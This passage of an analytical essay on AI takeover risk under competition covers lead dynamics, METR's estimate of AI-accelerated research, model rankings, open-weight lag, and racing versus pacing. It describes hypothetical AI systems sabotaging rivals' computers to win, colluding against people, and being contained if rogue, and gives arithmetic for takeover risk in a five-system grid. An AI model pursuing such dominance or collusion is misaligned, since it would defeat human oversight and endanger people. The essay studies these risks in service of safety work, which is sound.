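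Millidge notes that training a successor now seems to take three to six months, so a system in a close race would have time for very few rounds of improvement. Getting more computing power and electricity also takes months or years. He acknowledges that a system could improve faster if it learned new skills as it worked, or rewrote the software around the model instead of training a new one.

A leader would also have to use its advantage before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks the quickest way to do this would be to sabotage rival companies' computers, and that winning political power or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long.

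Even without a sudden breakthrough, a small lead could grow, since a system with more resources can use them to acquire more. Millidge expects weaker systems to prevent this by allying against the leader. For example, a leader with 30% of the power could beat any one of seven rivals with 10% each, but not four of them together. His evidence comes mostly from multiplayer strategy games, where players can talk instantly and care only about winning. He also sees something similar in the wars of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe.

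On a grid, an alliance of weaker systems against a stronger one would conflict with limits on communication between systems. Those limits make it harder for systems to collude against people, but they also make it harder for the weaker systems to warn one another. People would have to receive the warnings and organise the response themselves.

Millidge also worries about how lasting competition would affect AI systems that start out caring about people. A system that puts effort into human welfare has less left for growth. Suppose two groups of AIs begin equally large, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8% because it also looks after people. After 50 years the first group is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 100 years it is more than six times as large. Something similar could happen on a grid if the operator kept replacing cautious models with cheaper or faster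 ones.

Millidge thinks competition also has advantages. If no single system is powerful enough to determine the outcome alone, developers can learn from an early failure and do better with the next model. Trustworthy systems can also contain a rogue one if there are enough of them and attacking isn't much easier than defending.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a good deal of the research that improves AI, so the company with the best model may also have the best AI researcher. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much this had sped up progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck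 that would prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

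There is also evidence that AI systems are still worse than human researchers at inventing new techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which leading models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up coding and experiments without having the best ideas.

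Faster research by the leading developer doesn't necessarily put its rivals more months behind. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader starts to progress twice as fast. If the rival continues at the old pace, it will be six months behind after another three months. If the rival also speeds up once its models reach the level at which the leader sped up, it will stay three months behind, but those three months will contain as much progress as six used to. In both cases, the leader's advantage in capability grows. METR studied only one company, so we can't tell from its estimate which of these is happening.

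### How close the developers are

Independent rankings put the three leading developers close together. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general ability into one score. Its page on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model the highest score, 65. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above an earlier model's 57. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Google's newest model 61.

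The ranking of AI models changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 was first when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index on 27 October, but at least four newer models had overtaken it by 18 November. The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

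Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

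The gap between open-weight models and the leading models looks larger on private tests, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum post, found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. When Artificial Analysis switched to harder and mostly private tests, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. One likely reason is that developers can train models on public questions or similar ones.

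According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for whether a system can defend itself. If that were the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, any attack that took less than six months to prepare would succeed. The lag is a problem for operators who want their own copies of models so that no official can have them withdrawn. Open-weight models are the easiest to copy, but they would be the weakest members of a quorum unless the operator gave them outside protection.

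These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer could be much further ahead with a model it hasn't released. A lead of a few points could also matter far more in a cyberattack than in an exam.

### Staying level without rushing

Close competition makes it harder for one system to dominate, but it also gives every developer a reason to hurry. Millidge points out that even a developer with no chance of winning could reduce the danger of a single dominant AI by racing, because a smaller lead gives the winner less time to act. But racing may leave less time for safety work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, the race itself raises the risk of war between great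 powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

In the five-system grid, suppose careful development leaves each system with a 10% chance of being compromised but lets one become strong enough to win over two others. The takeover risk is then 10.3%. If the developers instead race and stay level, but haste raises each system's chance to 20%, the risk is 5.8%, so racing is safer. If haste raises it to 30%, the risk is 16%. The two strategies are equally risky at about 25%. That figure would be lower if hurried developers all cut the same corners, since their systems would then be more likely to fail together.

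Slowing down together might avoid this choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that commercial incentives can otherwise produce a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei's legislative proposals include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and that OpenAI also favours pacing.

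The form of such a limit would affect the balance between developers. If every company halved its pace on the same day, a rival three months behind would become six months behind, and the leader would have longer to act. If the limit applied only above a certain level of capability, the leader would have to slow down first, and the others could close some of the gap. A leading company might therefore prefer the first kind of limit.

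Another option is to help more developers compete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that this would make people safer overall, because it would become harder to stop anyone from building dangerous systems, or to find and disable them afterwards. They have more confidence in making attackers lose more when an attack fails, and in using AI to find and fix software flaws before an attacker exploits them. A grid operator could protect weaker systems this way without waiting for their developers to catch up, although protecting all five with the same AI tool would create a new common cause of failure.
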